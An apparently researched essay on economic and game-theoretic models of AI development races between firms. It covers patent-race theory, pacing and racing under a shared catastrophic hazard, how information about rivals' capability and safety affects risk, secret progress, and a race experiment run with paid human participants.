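A developer that sees it has fallen behind its rivals can work harder or give up, and one that sees it is ahead can keep going or wait for the others. Economists studied these choices in the 1980s with models of patent races, in which the first firm to make an invention takes most of the profit. Those models leave out any danger shared by the firms, but they show how a lead affects how hard both firms work.

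### Leaders, followers and firms that give up

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that a tiny head start can make a rival quit at the start of a race. In its first example, a firm's chance of making the invention rises with its experience. One firm alone would expect a profit, but if two firms both kept going to the end, each would expect a loss. Once a firm has gained enough experience through research, it can expect to profit from continuing even if its rival stays in. The firm that started first reaches this point first, and the other then has to quit. The second firm can foresee this, so it quits at the start, even if it is only a day behind and has almost as good a chance of winning.

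A firm that is behind has more reason to compete if it can overtake the leader. It could do so by getting lucky in an early stage of the research, or by catching up before the leader notices. In one example, firms see each other's progress one period late. In each period, a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. A firm that is two or more steps behind gives up. If the firms are tied and close to the end, both take two steps per period.

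If two rivals in a patent race are one step apart, each has to guess what the other will do. Suppose the patent is worth $100 million, one step costs $4 million, and sprinting, or taking two steps at once, costs $10 million. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. The leader would prefer to take just one step, but if the follower sprinted, they would tie. In equilibrium, the leader sprints 80% of the time, although the follower gives up 88% of the time. So a close rival can make a leader sprint most of the time even if the rival usually drops out.

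Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition otherwise affects the winner only in the first stage. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains that the lead needed to discourage a rival depends on the distance from the finish, how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research.

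Luck, which these results leave out, gives followers a reason to stay in the race. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) found the same pattern in a two-stage race. When the follower draws level, both firms speed up because the former leader has more to lose and the follower has more to win. In the paper's simulations, a firm that fell behind never responded by working harder.

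A laboratory test found only limited support for the theory in the 1987 paper *Racing with uncertainty*. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

Patent-race theory gives a leader a reason not to pause, because the race becomes fiercer when a rival catches up. If American frontier developers are as close together as Amodei says, they are already in the fiercest part of such a race. A follower in AI also has less reason to quit than one in a patent race, since it can earn money without coming first.

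### Adding a shared hazard

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, letting a rival catch up can instead allow both firms to slow down. Each of the model's two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Each immediately sees what the other does. A firm's capability is its total progress so far.

In this model, safety research and institutions can handle AI up to a certain level of capability, called the safety threshold. The threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than firms advance when they race. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove this risk immediately, because existing systems stay above the threshold until it catches up. Pacing means advancing at speed g, as fast as the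 threshold rises.

Unlike a patent race, this one has no finish line. A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

Racing therefore makes a firm's profits grow at rate α, and a rival's racing makes them shrink at rate β. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. If a period lasts 20 years, a firm's own racing adds 10 percentage points a year to its profit growth, its rival's racing subtracts 5, and the discount rate is 15% a year. Safety advances half as fast as a racing firm.

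When both firms start at the safety threshold and pace forever, each firm's future profits are worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.40

This is 0.40 of a period's profit at the current rate, or eight years of profit. If both race forever and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, each gets

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (2 + λ)

The hazard then determines which kinds of behavior are stable:

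| Hazard per period | Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0.40 | 0.36 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 6% | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

The boundaries between these regions are at hazards of 0.5 and 1.0, or 2.5% and 5% a year. The lower boundary equals (1 − g)(α − β), which is how much faster profits grow if both firms race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this boundary, racing together is more profitable than pacing together. A firm can also guarantee itself the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so no promise or threat could keep it pacing forever.

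The upper boundary is (1 − g)α, the extra growth a firm gets from racing if its rival's speed doesn't change. Above it, a leader at the safety threshold would rather slow down for a while, even if its rival never did, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Profits are a poor guide to what is safe. At a hazard of 1.5% a year, both firms do best by racing, but the chance of a disaster within 20 years is 26%. In the model, the only harm from a disaster is the loss of the firms' own profits. If the firms also cared about harm to other people, they would start pacing at a lower hazard.

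### Why racing and pacing can both last

Between the two boundaries, each firm would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows why with an example in which the hazard starts at zero and rises as the leading firm moves further above the safety threshold, by about 0.8 percentage points for each year of racing. For a firm deciding whether to race from the threshold, this is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9, or 4.5% a year.

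One firm is at the threshold, and its rival would need two years at full speed to cover the gap between them. If both race, the leader's payoff is 0.3448. If the leader paces instead, the rival catches up in four years. The leader's profits stay flat during that time, because its own progress adds as much as its rival's progress takes away. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too. The leader has avoided four years of danger but lost its lead, and its payoff is 0.3396.

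The leader therefore shouldn't slow down if it is sure that its rival will always race, because doing so would lower its payoff by 1.5%. But if the rival would also pace after catching up, slowing down raises the leader's payoff by about 7%, to about 0.370 under the same formulas.

With these numbers, the leader gives up fairly little by slowing down temporarily to test its rival's intentions. The slowdown is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will pace once they are level. That is far below the two-thirds needed in the earlier assurance game, where a firm chose once and couldn't correct its mistake.

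### Waiting for a rival to catch up

In the pacing equilibrium, a follower always races until it has caught up. Its progress adds no danger, since only the leading firm's capability determines the hazard. While the leader waits, it paces if it is at the safety threshold and pauses if it is above the threshold. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, they advance together at speed g.

A leader that waits loses its advantage, so it will wait only if its lead is small enough. At a constant hazard of 4% a year, a leader at the safety threshold would wait for a rival up to about 3.4 years of full-speed work behind. Close races, which are the fiercest in patent-race theory, are therefore the easiest to slow down in this model. American frontier developers are close enough that the leader might lose little by waiting, but the 3.4-year figure is based on invented rates of profit and risk.

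Firms also have to stop before they are too far above the threshold. If two firms are level and the hazard is again 4% a year, they pause only if safety can catch up within about two years. During a longer pause, they would lose too much growth while still facing the danger from their existing systems. Two firms that started at the threshold would pass this point after racing for about two years, and would then race forever. So a pause that would work early in a race may fail later, even if the hazard, the firms and their profits from each step of progress stay the same.

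If the hazard is constant, the leader either pauses immediately or never pauses. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the leader may race a little further and then pause. In one such case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower catches up while the leader is paused, and both then stay paused until safety reaches their level. A leader that is still speeding up may therefore intend to stop later, although its rival would probably find that hard to believe.

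### The threat of renewed racing

Pacing lasts at intermediate levels of hazard because each firm would respond if the other sped up. To see how much this matters, imagine that both firms start at the threshold and have to choose one speed forever. At a constant hazard of 4% a year, each firm's payoffs are:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| **Firm races** | 0.43 | 0.36 |

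This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms would race. But when they can change speed at any moment, neither can get the 0.43, because if one starts racing, the other immediately does too. A firm that breaks away can get only 0.36, less than the 0.40 from pacing.

One strategy that uses this threat is a *grim trigger*, in which both firms pace until either departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. This can sustain permanent pacing if pacing together is at least as profitable for each firm as racing together and the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary of 5% a year. Below that boundary, the threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

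Above 5% a year, a firm might not want to carry out the threat, but the threat isn't needed. At 6%, a firm that raced while its rival kept pacing would get only 0.37, so it would rather pace and get 0.40, even if its rival wouldn't punish it for racing.

A grim trigger would be dangerous in practice, because a single misunderstanding would start a permanent race. The leader-and-follower strategy is more forgiving. After a small breakaway, the leader waits, the other firm catches up, and both go back to pacing. This works only if the leader isn't too far above the threshold after the breakaway, so even forgiving firms would have to respond quickly.

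Both strategies also require firms to see a breakaway when it starts. If a firm can make progress in secret, it can build a lead before its rival responds and keep some of the gain from racing alone.

Cooperation between firms doesn't necessarily make AI safer, though, because a stable understanding between patient firms could be an agreement to take risks. If a firm's own progress raises its profits fast enough, both firms can earn more by taking turns moving above the safety threshold than by pacing. This requires α to be greater than the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. The example doesn't meet this condition, since α is 2 and the sum is 3.8 at a hazard of 0.8.

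### When the catastrophe drops out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the claim that a worse disaster deters nobody comes from a different kind of race. Two players can each deploy a powerful AI system, and the race ends when one of them does. The system is safe with probability π and then creates value V. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I and gets all the value except a share S, which goes to the follower. If the system is unsafe, both lose D. Their expected payoffs are

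Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a player subtracts one from the other to decide whether to go first, it cancels out. Going first is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

as long as the follower's share is less than half. D doesn't appear in this condition.

For example, say a system would be worth $100 billion, costs $20 billion to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. The follower gets nothing. The payoffs in billions of dollars are:

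| Loss to each firm in a disaster | Firm deploys first | Rival deploys first | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −40 | −100 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −940 | −1,000 | 0 |

In every row, a firm does $60 billion better by deploying first than by letting its rival do so. Both firms therefore try to be first, although even the winner expects to lose money. The paper calls the range of values for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from $25 billion to $150 billion if a disaster costs each firm $500 billion, and from $25 billion to $1,275 billion if it costs ten times as much.

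The prospect of a worse disaster can speed up the race if a firm believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, it also expects going first to reduce the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. If a disaster would cost $500 billion, that reduction raises the advantage of deploying first from $60 billion to $110 billion. At $5,000 billion, the advantage is $560 billion. Both firms may believe they are the more careful one, so the firms that most fear a disaster could also hurry the most.

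### What separates the two results

The two models differ in the last column of the table. In the preemption model, a firm assumes its rival will accelerate, so it compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first and doesn't consider the possibility that both hold back.

Raising the loss from $500 billion to $5,000 billion had no effect on the firm's choice when the rival was certain to go ahead, but it matters if there is some chance that the rival would also hold back. The firm should wait if that chance is above 60% with the smaller loss, or above 6% with the larger one.

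*Strategic Preemption* contrasts its model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of moving first. Players in that model decide before the race starts whether to cooperate, whereas the preemption model begins when the race is already underway.

A similar cancellation occurs in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but only for some firms. A follower faces the hazard its rival creates whether the follower races or pauses, so that hazard gives it no reason to slow down. The same is true of a firm that is level with a rival that never stops. But a leader reduces the hazard by slowing down, and its rival may also slow down after catching up. The two models therefore imply the same response to a rival that will race regardless, but differ on whether rivals behave that way.

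In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can never restart after they stop, yet the race still ends if everyone can see who has stopped, so the difference is not whether firms can reverse their decisions. Fudenberg and Koh reason backward from the last active firm. At a certain level of risk, a firm that is the only one still developing would prefer to stop. If two are active, each knows that the other would see it stop and then stop too, so neither goes any further. The argument also works for more than two firms, because each one that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same decision.

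This limits the race, but the limit may be far from safe. Suppose each year of a firm's own progress raises its profits by 10%, each year of its rival's progress lowers them by 5%, and the hazard of a disaster during development rises by one percentage point a year. Fudenberg and Koh's conditions imply that the leading firm stops after ten years, when the hazard has reached 10% a year. By then, there is a 39% chance that a disaster has happened. The firms' combined profits would be highest if both stopped after five years, when that chance would be 12%.

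Stopping permanently is therefore compatible with restraint, as long as others can respond to it. But if a single irreversible deployment settles who wins, a rival can't respond by catching up or threatening to race, so it is more reasonable to assume that waiting means losing. The preemption model fits AI best if one system could give its developer a permanent advantage, and worst if firms keep releasing systems that others can soon match.

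### How the result depends on two firms and a known risk

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers only two firms. If its formulas also apply to larger groups, more competitors could make pacing more attractive. For example, a firm might have four rivals that each cut its profit growth by 2 percentage points a year when they race, while the single rival in the earlier example cut it by 5. Racing together would then raise profits by only 2% a year instead of 5%. The lower boundary would fall from a hazard of 2.5% a year to 1%, while the upper one would stay at 5%. Pacing could be stable over a wider range of hazards, but racing would also remain stable.

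The greater difficulty is that a single firm that keeps racing soon determines the risk to all the others, which then lose profits by going slowly without becoming any safer. The others can wait while a firm is behind, but they need it to slow down once it catches up.

The firms in the model also know the hazard and agree on it. If instead one firm thinks it is 4% a year and its rival thinks it is 1.5%, the rival expects a payoff of 0.43 if both race and 0.40 if both pace. The threat of a race doesn't deter the rival, because it prefers racing. The first firm will then race too, since racing is its best response at 4%.

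Real estimates differ by much more than this, as the gap between the surveys of AI researchers and Gan's scenario shows. Firms would also have to agree on where the safety threshold is. In the model, they can always see it, but nobody has a comparable measure for real AI systems. A firm that thinks its models are still below the threshold will see no reason to pause, even if it agrees with its rivals about the danger of crossing it.

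### If safety doesn't advance by itself

In the model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Pacing is easier to sustain when that speed is higher, because pacing firms can move faster without outpacing safety and so give up less growth. If safety advances at 80% of racing speed instead of 50%, the boundaries fall to hazards of 1% and 2% a year. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research makes firms race faster.

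Better safety research can't guarantee that firms will show restraint. If the hazard rises in proportion to distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm. In that case, the firms move away from the threshold so slowly that racing is only slightly more dangerous than pacing.

In reality, firms do much of the safety research themselves. A pause could speed it up if they moved staff and chips from capability research to safety. It could also slow it down if researchers needed newer models to study, or if firms used the pause to cut costs. At a hazard of 4% a year, pacing stops being an equilibrium if safety research advances less than a fifth as fast as it does when firms race. So a slowdown that also held back safety research could remove the firms' reason to keep to the slowdown.

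The model also assumes that development costs nothing. In practice, a firm that paused could save some of its research spending, which would make waiting more attractive. But it would still have to pay its fixed bills for chips and servers, which could make it impatient to start again.

The threat of renewed racing depends most on the assumption that the race has no end. A firm paces itself because its rival could otherwise make its future less profitable by racing again. If the firm expects its next system to improve itself and secure a permanent lead, it has little to fear from the rival afterward.

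## What firms know about each other's progress

The threat that rivals will resume racing can hold a firm back only if those rivals would notice it speeding up. Developers do much of their work in private, so they often have to guess what their competitors are doing.

A firm can judge how close the race is if it knows how capable its rival's best model is. If it knows how fast the rival is improving that model, it can judge whether the rival is holding back. It may also know how much the rival does to make the model safe, and can then judge how dangerous it would be to let the rival win. Knowing more about each other doesn't always make firms more careful.

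### Why knowing who is ahead can be dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is least likely when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. One case of the model has two teams whose capabilities can each be anywhere from 0 to 1 (µ = 1), and which consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1).

If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, both choose a safety level of 1/2. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can only sustain a safety level equal to its lead. The average lead is 1/3, so the winner's average safety is also 1/3. Sharing the information therefore raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

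Close races cause most of the damage. If a team knows neither its own capability nor its rival's, cutting safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. If two teams know that they are level, the same cut turns a tie into a certain win, so both keep cutting safety until almost none is left. The lead is below 0.1 in 19% of races, and in those races the winner's safety is also below 0.1. Shared information makes the winner safer only if the lead is more than 1/2, which happens in a quarter of races.

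The paper's formulas also cover teams that know only their own capability. For two teams, the winner's average safety is:

| µ | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, so a reckless team can win only if both teams are weak. When capability matters more (µ = 2), two weak teams are less common than a close race, so sharing information makes the race more dangerous. But when enmity is only 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, and sharing information makes the race safer.

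Real firms know a lot about their own models, so their choice is mostly between the last two columns. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability and enmity are low, and keep it private when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In the Armstrong model, even the tiniest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They write about states, but economists often use the same kind of formula for innovation races between firms. A competitor with a given lead in score, meaning capability minus safety level, wins with probability

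1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If m is 0, the winner is a coin toss. If m is very large, the higher score almost always wins.

Suppose two firms know that they are equally capable, and enmity is 0.9. If one cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, d, its chance of winning rises by md/4. Winning safely instead of losing is worth 0.9s, so the cut gains the firm 0.9s × md/4. The firm also wins half the time anyway, so the extra risk costs it d/2. The two are equal at s = 2/(0.9m), which gives these safety levels:

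| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety level of two firms that know they are level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that sharing information about capabilities is more dangerous than keeping it private only when the race is highly decisive. In their main example, the two conditions are equally dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, firms that learn they are far apart compete less, and firms that learn they are close have less to gain from cutting corners. It is still at least as safe for firms to know no one's capabilities, including their own, as for each to know only its own.

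Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as in much of today's AI development. But the race for customers seems less decisive, since several developers can sell good models at once. Openness about capability might therefore do little harm in today's market, but much more harm if firms expected the next advance to settle who wins.

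### Mistakes about a rival

A firm that overestimates its rival may sacrifice more safety than it needs to in order to win. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and a leader in the Armstrong model is 0.4 ahead. It could choose a safety level of 0.5 and still win. If it wrongly thinks its lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.125. It still wins, but the chance of disaster is 87.5% instead of 50%.

A firm that learns it is far behind can become more careful, because it has little reason to risk cutting safety when doing so barely raises its chance of winning. In a race with a decisiveness of 10, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a firm's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points if it is level with its rival, but by less than 0.1 points if its score is 0.5 lower than its rival's.

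Overestimating a rival is dangerous if it makes a leader think the race is close, but it may reduce the danger if it makes a follower think the race is lost. Even an accurate belief that the gap is large may not make every firm more cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

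Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their main historical example of overestimation. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly built more missiles instead of giving up. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its claims.

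It is hard to know from one case whether proof of a rival's lead would have discouraged the United States. The country already thought it was far behind, and it had the money to catch up, so proof might have made it build even faster. A well-funded AI company could react the same way to a competitor's boast about a secret breakthrough. Exaggerating progress to discourage rivals is therefore risky, especially if they can't check the claim but can afford to respond.

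### Knowing how careful a rival is

A firm has less reason to fear losing to a careful rival. Suppose enmity is 0.4, and a firm would have to lower its safety level to 0.5 to win. Winning is then worth 0.5 on average. If the rival's safety level is 0.9, letting the rival win is worth 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, so the firm prefers to lose. If the rival's level is 0.3, losing is worth only 0.18, and the firm prefers to win.

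Evidence that a firm is doing good safety work can slow a race, and evidence that it is careless can speed the race up. If firms can't see each other's safety work, they may race to keep even a careful rival from winning.

The effect can be different if the loser's technology is also dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which the risk depends on a weighted average of both competitors' safety levels. If the two levels count equally, enmity is 0.9 and nobody knows any capabilities, each competitor's safety level is 45% lower than it would be if only the winner's counted, unless complete safety was already the best choice. Precautions slow each competitor as much as before but have only half as much effect on the outcome. A firm that sees a careful rival might then cut its own precautions and rely on the rival's.

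### Racing in secret

The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can normally see each other's progress immediately. An extension of the model adds a *deployment lag*, the time between when a firm builds a capability internally and when its rivals can see it. During the lag, the new capability earns no profit and creates no risk.

Suppose the lag is two years, both firms have promised to pace, and one secretly starts racing in January 2030. Its rival sees the first sign in January 2032 and starts racing too, but the rival's faster progress takes another two years to reach the market. During 2032 and 2033, the cheater deploys new capabilities at full speed while its rival's products still improve at the pacing speed. If safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, the cheater ends up with a lasting lead equal to one year of full-speed work.

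Cheating also harms the cheater. Its deployed models move above the safety threshold, which exposes both firms to a disaster, and its rival races from then on. Cheating is worthwhile only if the profits from the lead outweigh these losses.

With the same numbers as before (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5), pacing is worth 0.40 of a period's profit. If the hazard is a constant λ and the lag is L, cheating is worth

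1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)]

The first term is what the cheater would get if its rival never noticed. The rest is what it loses because the rival eventually responds, and this loss shrinks as the lag grows. At a hazard of 0.8, or 4% a year if a period lasts 20 years, cheating is worth 0.36 with no lag, 0.39 with a lag of five years and 0.41 with a lag of ten. Setting the formula equal to 0.40 gives the longest lag at which pacing can last:

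| Hazard per period | Hazard per year | Longest lag in periods | Longest lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3% | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0.35 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 0.61 | 12.2 |
| 1.0 or more | 5% or more | Any | Any |

The lag in seeing a rival's progress matters only at hazards between 2.5% and 5% a year, where pacing depends on the threat of renewed racing. It matters most there when the hazard is just high enough for pacing. Even with no lag, both firms might still race.

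The model's time scale is invented, so its lags of several years may be harder to stay within than they sound. If profits, risks, discounting and technology all moved ten times as fast, the three lags of 1.8, 7.0 and 12.2 years would shrink to about 2, 8 and 15 months. A few months of secret progress could then be enough to end pacing at the lowest of those hazards.

A model probably also creates some risk before its developer releases it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models. If secret progress is dangerous from the start, a cheater faces some of the risk sooner, which makes cheating less attractive, but it also exposes its rivals and the public to a danger they can't see.

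### Noticing that a rival has stopped

Firms may also need to know when a rival slows down. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can't restart once they stop. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices and stops too, and the danger continues while the rival is still making progress.

Suppose a year of a firm's own progress raises its profits by 10%, a year of its rival's progress lowers them by 5%, the discount rate is 15% a year and the hazard rate of disaster is 12% a year. Both firms would be better off if both stopped. But under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, if news of a stop takes more than about 4.7 years on average to reach the other firm, neither gains by stopping first. Racing until disaster is then an equilibrium, although it wouldn't be if each firm could immediately see that the other had stopped.

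Faster news can also do harm when firms don't trust each other. Two firms might plan to stop on the same day, but each could secretly keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. A firm loses less by waiting for that proof if it would arrive sooner, but neither firm stops if both wait.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. The danger is great enough that two rational firms could still stop together if news took three periods to arrive on average. If it took one period, they would race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it took half a period, each would be willing to stop first, because a rational rival would follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, although a large one would help.

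### Why capability and speed have different effects

Seeing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous, while seeing its speed can help to slow the race down. Anyone who measures a model's capability every month can work out how fast it is improving, so the difference comes mainly from what firms can do with the information.

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses only once, so in a close race, a team that knows its rivals' progress learns only how little safety it has to give up to win. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can keep responding to each other, so a firm that stops cooperating gains less if its rival notices early.

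A single announcement that two firms are level might make them race harder. Regular measurements could help them keep an agreement, but they also show which firms are close to each other. If each firm expects the next system to bring a permanent lead, the last measurement before it arrives could cause the kind of undercutting that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

An inspector could reduce this danger by reporting whether a firm had stayed below an agreed speed without publishing its model's scores. Rivals would learn whether the firm was keeping its promise, but not exactly how far they had to go to overtake it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag before rivals learn of a breakaway.

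### What rivals can see today

A public release is the clearest evidence of a rival's capability, because competitors can test the model themselves. But the release date is poor evidence of when the rival reached that capability. Suppose one firm finishes a model in February and releases it in June, while another finishes an equally good one in June and releases it in July. Their releases are one month apart, but the first firm was four months ahead. If the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, as Amodei says, differences in how long they hold models back could hide which one is ahead.

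Other signs are even harder to interpret. A new data center shows how much computing power a firm will have, but not whether it will use that power to train models, test them or serve customers. Outsiders could use Anthropic's prospectus to estimate how much of the firm's computing power went to research and internal use, but that total combined safety and capability work. Job advertisements may show which teams a firm wants to expand, and new recruits may describe their former employer's practices. Leaks may reveal an unreleased model, but they are irregular and rivals may not be able to confirm them.

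Developers often publish a system card describing a new model and the tests they ran on it. This gives rivals some evidence of safety work, but usually only once the model is ready for release. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, says the current standard is to assess a single model at its public release. It considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for finding risks from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

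METR tried this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the study as evidence of a gap between what firms have internally and what they have released, which is why the model includes a lag.

Even this closer look gave rivals incomplete and late information. METR published its report on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment ended on 16 March. Of the five leading American developers, only xAI did not take part. The other four would still have had to guess about xAI, which matters if one racing firm is enough to make the others race. METR was also assessing the danger from the companies' agents, not whether each company was keeping to an agreed speed.

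The gap matters most for promises about what firms do before release. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. That wait could begin and end before anyone outside the company knows the model exists, so a rival that watched only public releases couldn't tell whether Anthropic had kept its promise.

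## Experiments with people and language models

Most race models assume that each firm works out its best response to its rivals and chooses it. People may not do this, even in a simple race with known payoffs. Researchers cannot run controlled experiments on real AI companies, but they have tested paid volunteers and language models in a small race, and have studied how scientists work when they compete to publish first.

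### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han turned a version of Han and colleagues' race model into an online game. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The participants were in their late twenties on average, and 44% came from South Africa.

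Each participant represented a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. A player also earned points in each round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

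Unsafe therefore always earned 1.4 points more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group. Suppose the maximum is 60% and the race lasts eight rounds. A player who chooses Unsafe four times moves 10 steps and beats a rival who chooses it twice and moves 9. The winner then has a 30% chance of losing everything, while the loser is certain to keep a few points.

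Participants got £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of £2 for every 100 points. The 100-point prize was therefore worth £2, and choosing Unsafe earned about 3 pence extra per round.

### What the payoffs predict

Suppose first that each player picks one action and sticks to it. If p is the maximum risk, a player's average payoff in points is:

| | Rival is always Safe | Rival is always Unsafe |
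|---|---|---|
| **Player is always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Player is always Unsafe** | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

The 59 points, for example, are half the prize plus nine rounds at 1 point each. Against a safe rival, Unsafe is better if 121.6(1 − p) is more than 59, or p is below about 0.515. Against an unsafe rival, Safe is better only if 68(1 − p) is less than 5.4, or p is above about 0.921. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose Unsafe when p is below 0.515, and for both to choose Safe when it is above 0.921. Between these values both outcomes are equilibria, which makes this an assurance game.

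The 60% and 90% groups were both in this middle range. With a maximum risk of 60%, a player should be safe only if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will be safe too. With a maximum of 90%, it needs to be only 3% sure, because a player that is always unsafe and wins will lose everything nine times in ten.

These thresholds don't hold if players can switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, as the participants could. Always choosing Safe is then not an equilibrium in any of the three groups, because a rival can choose Unsafe once and Safe from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this rival has a 10% chance of a setback and expects about 99 points instead of 59.

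Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, both players are unsafe throughout in every equilibrium. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start with Safe and copy each other, so they stay safe. A player who uses this strategy against an unsafe rival benefits from ending up half a step behind. Over nine rounds, the strategy earns 16.6 points without any risk, whereas a player who was unsafe from the start would tie and average 6.8.

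### How people played

The theory therefore predicts a sharp fall in unsafe choices between 60% and 90%. The participants didn't behave this way:

| Maximum risk | Share of Unsafe choices from the second round on |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han publicly registered a prediction that people would act more safely at 90% than at 60%. When they found no difference, they added the 10% group. Those participants chose Unsafe slightly more often, but 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant in a regression that adjusted for nationality and other personal traits and allowed for the two players in a pair influencing each other.

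The researchers' model of the four strategies fit these results only when they assumed that payoffs had little influence on which strategies spread. In the best-fitting version, a player who meets someone earning 50 more points copies that person's strategy about 62% of the time, not much above the 50% expected by chance.

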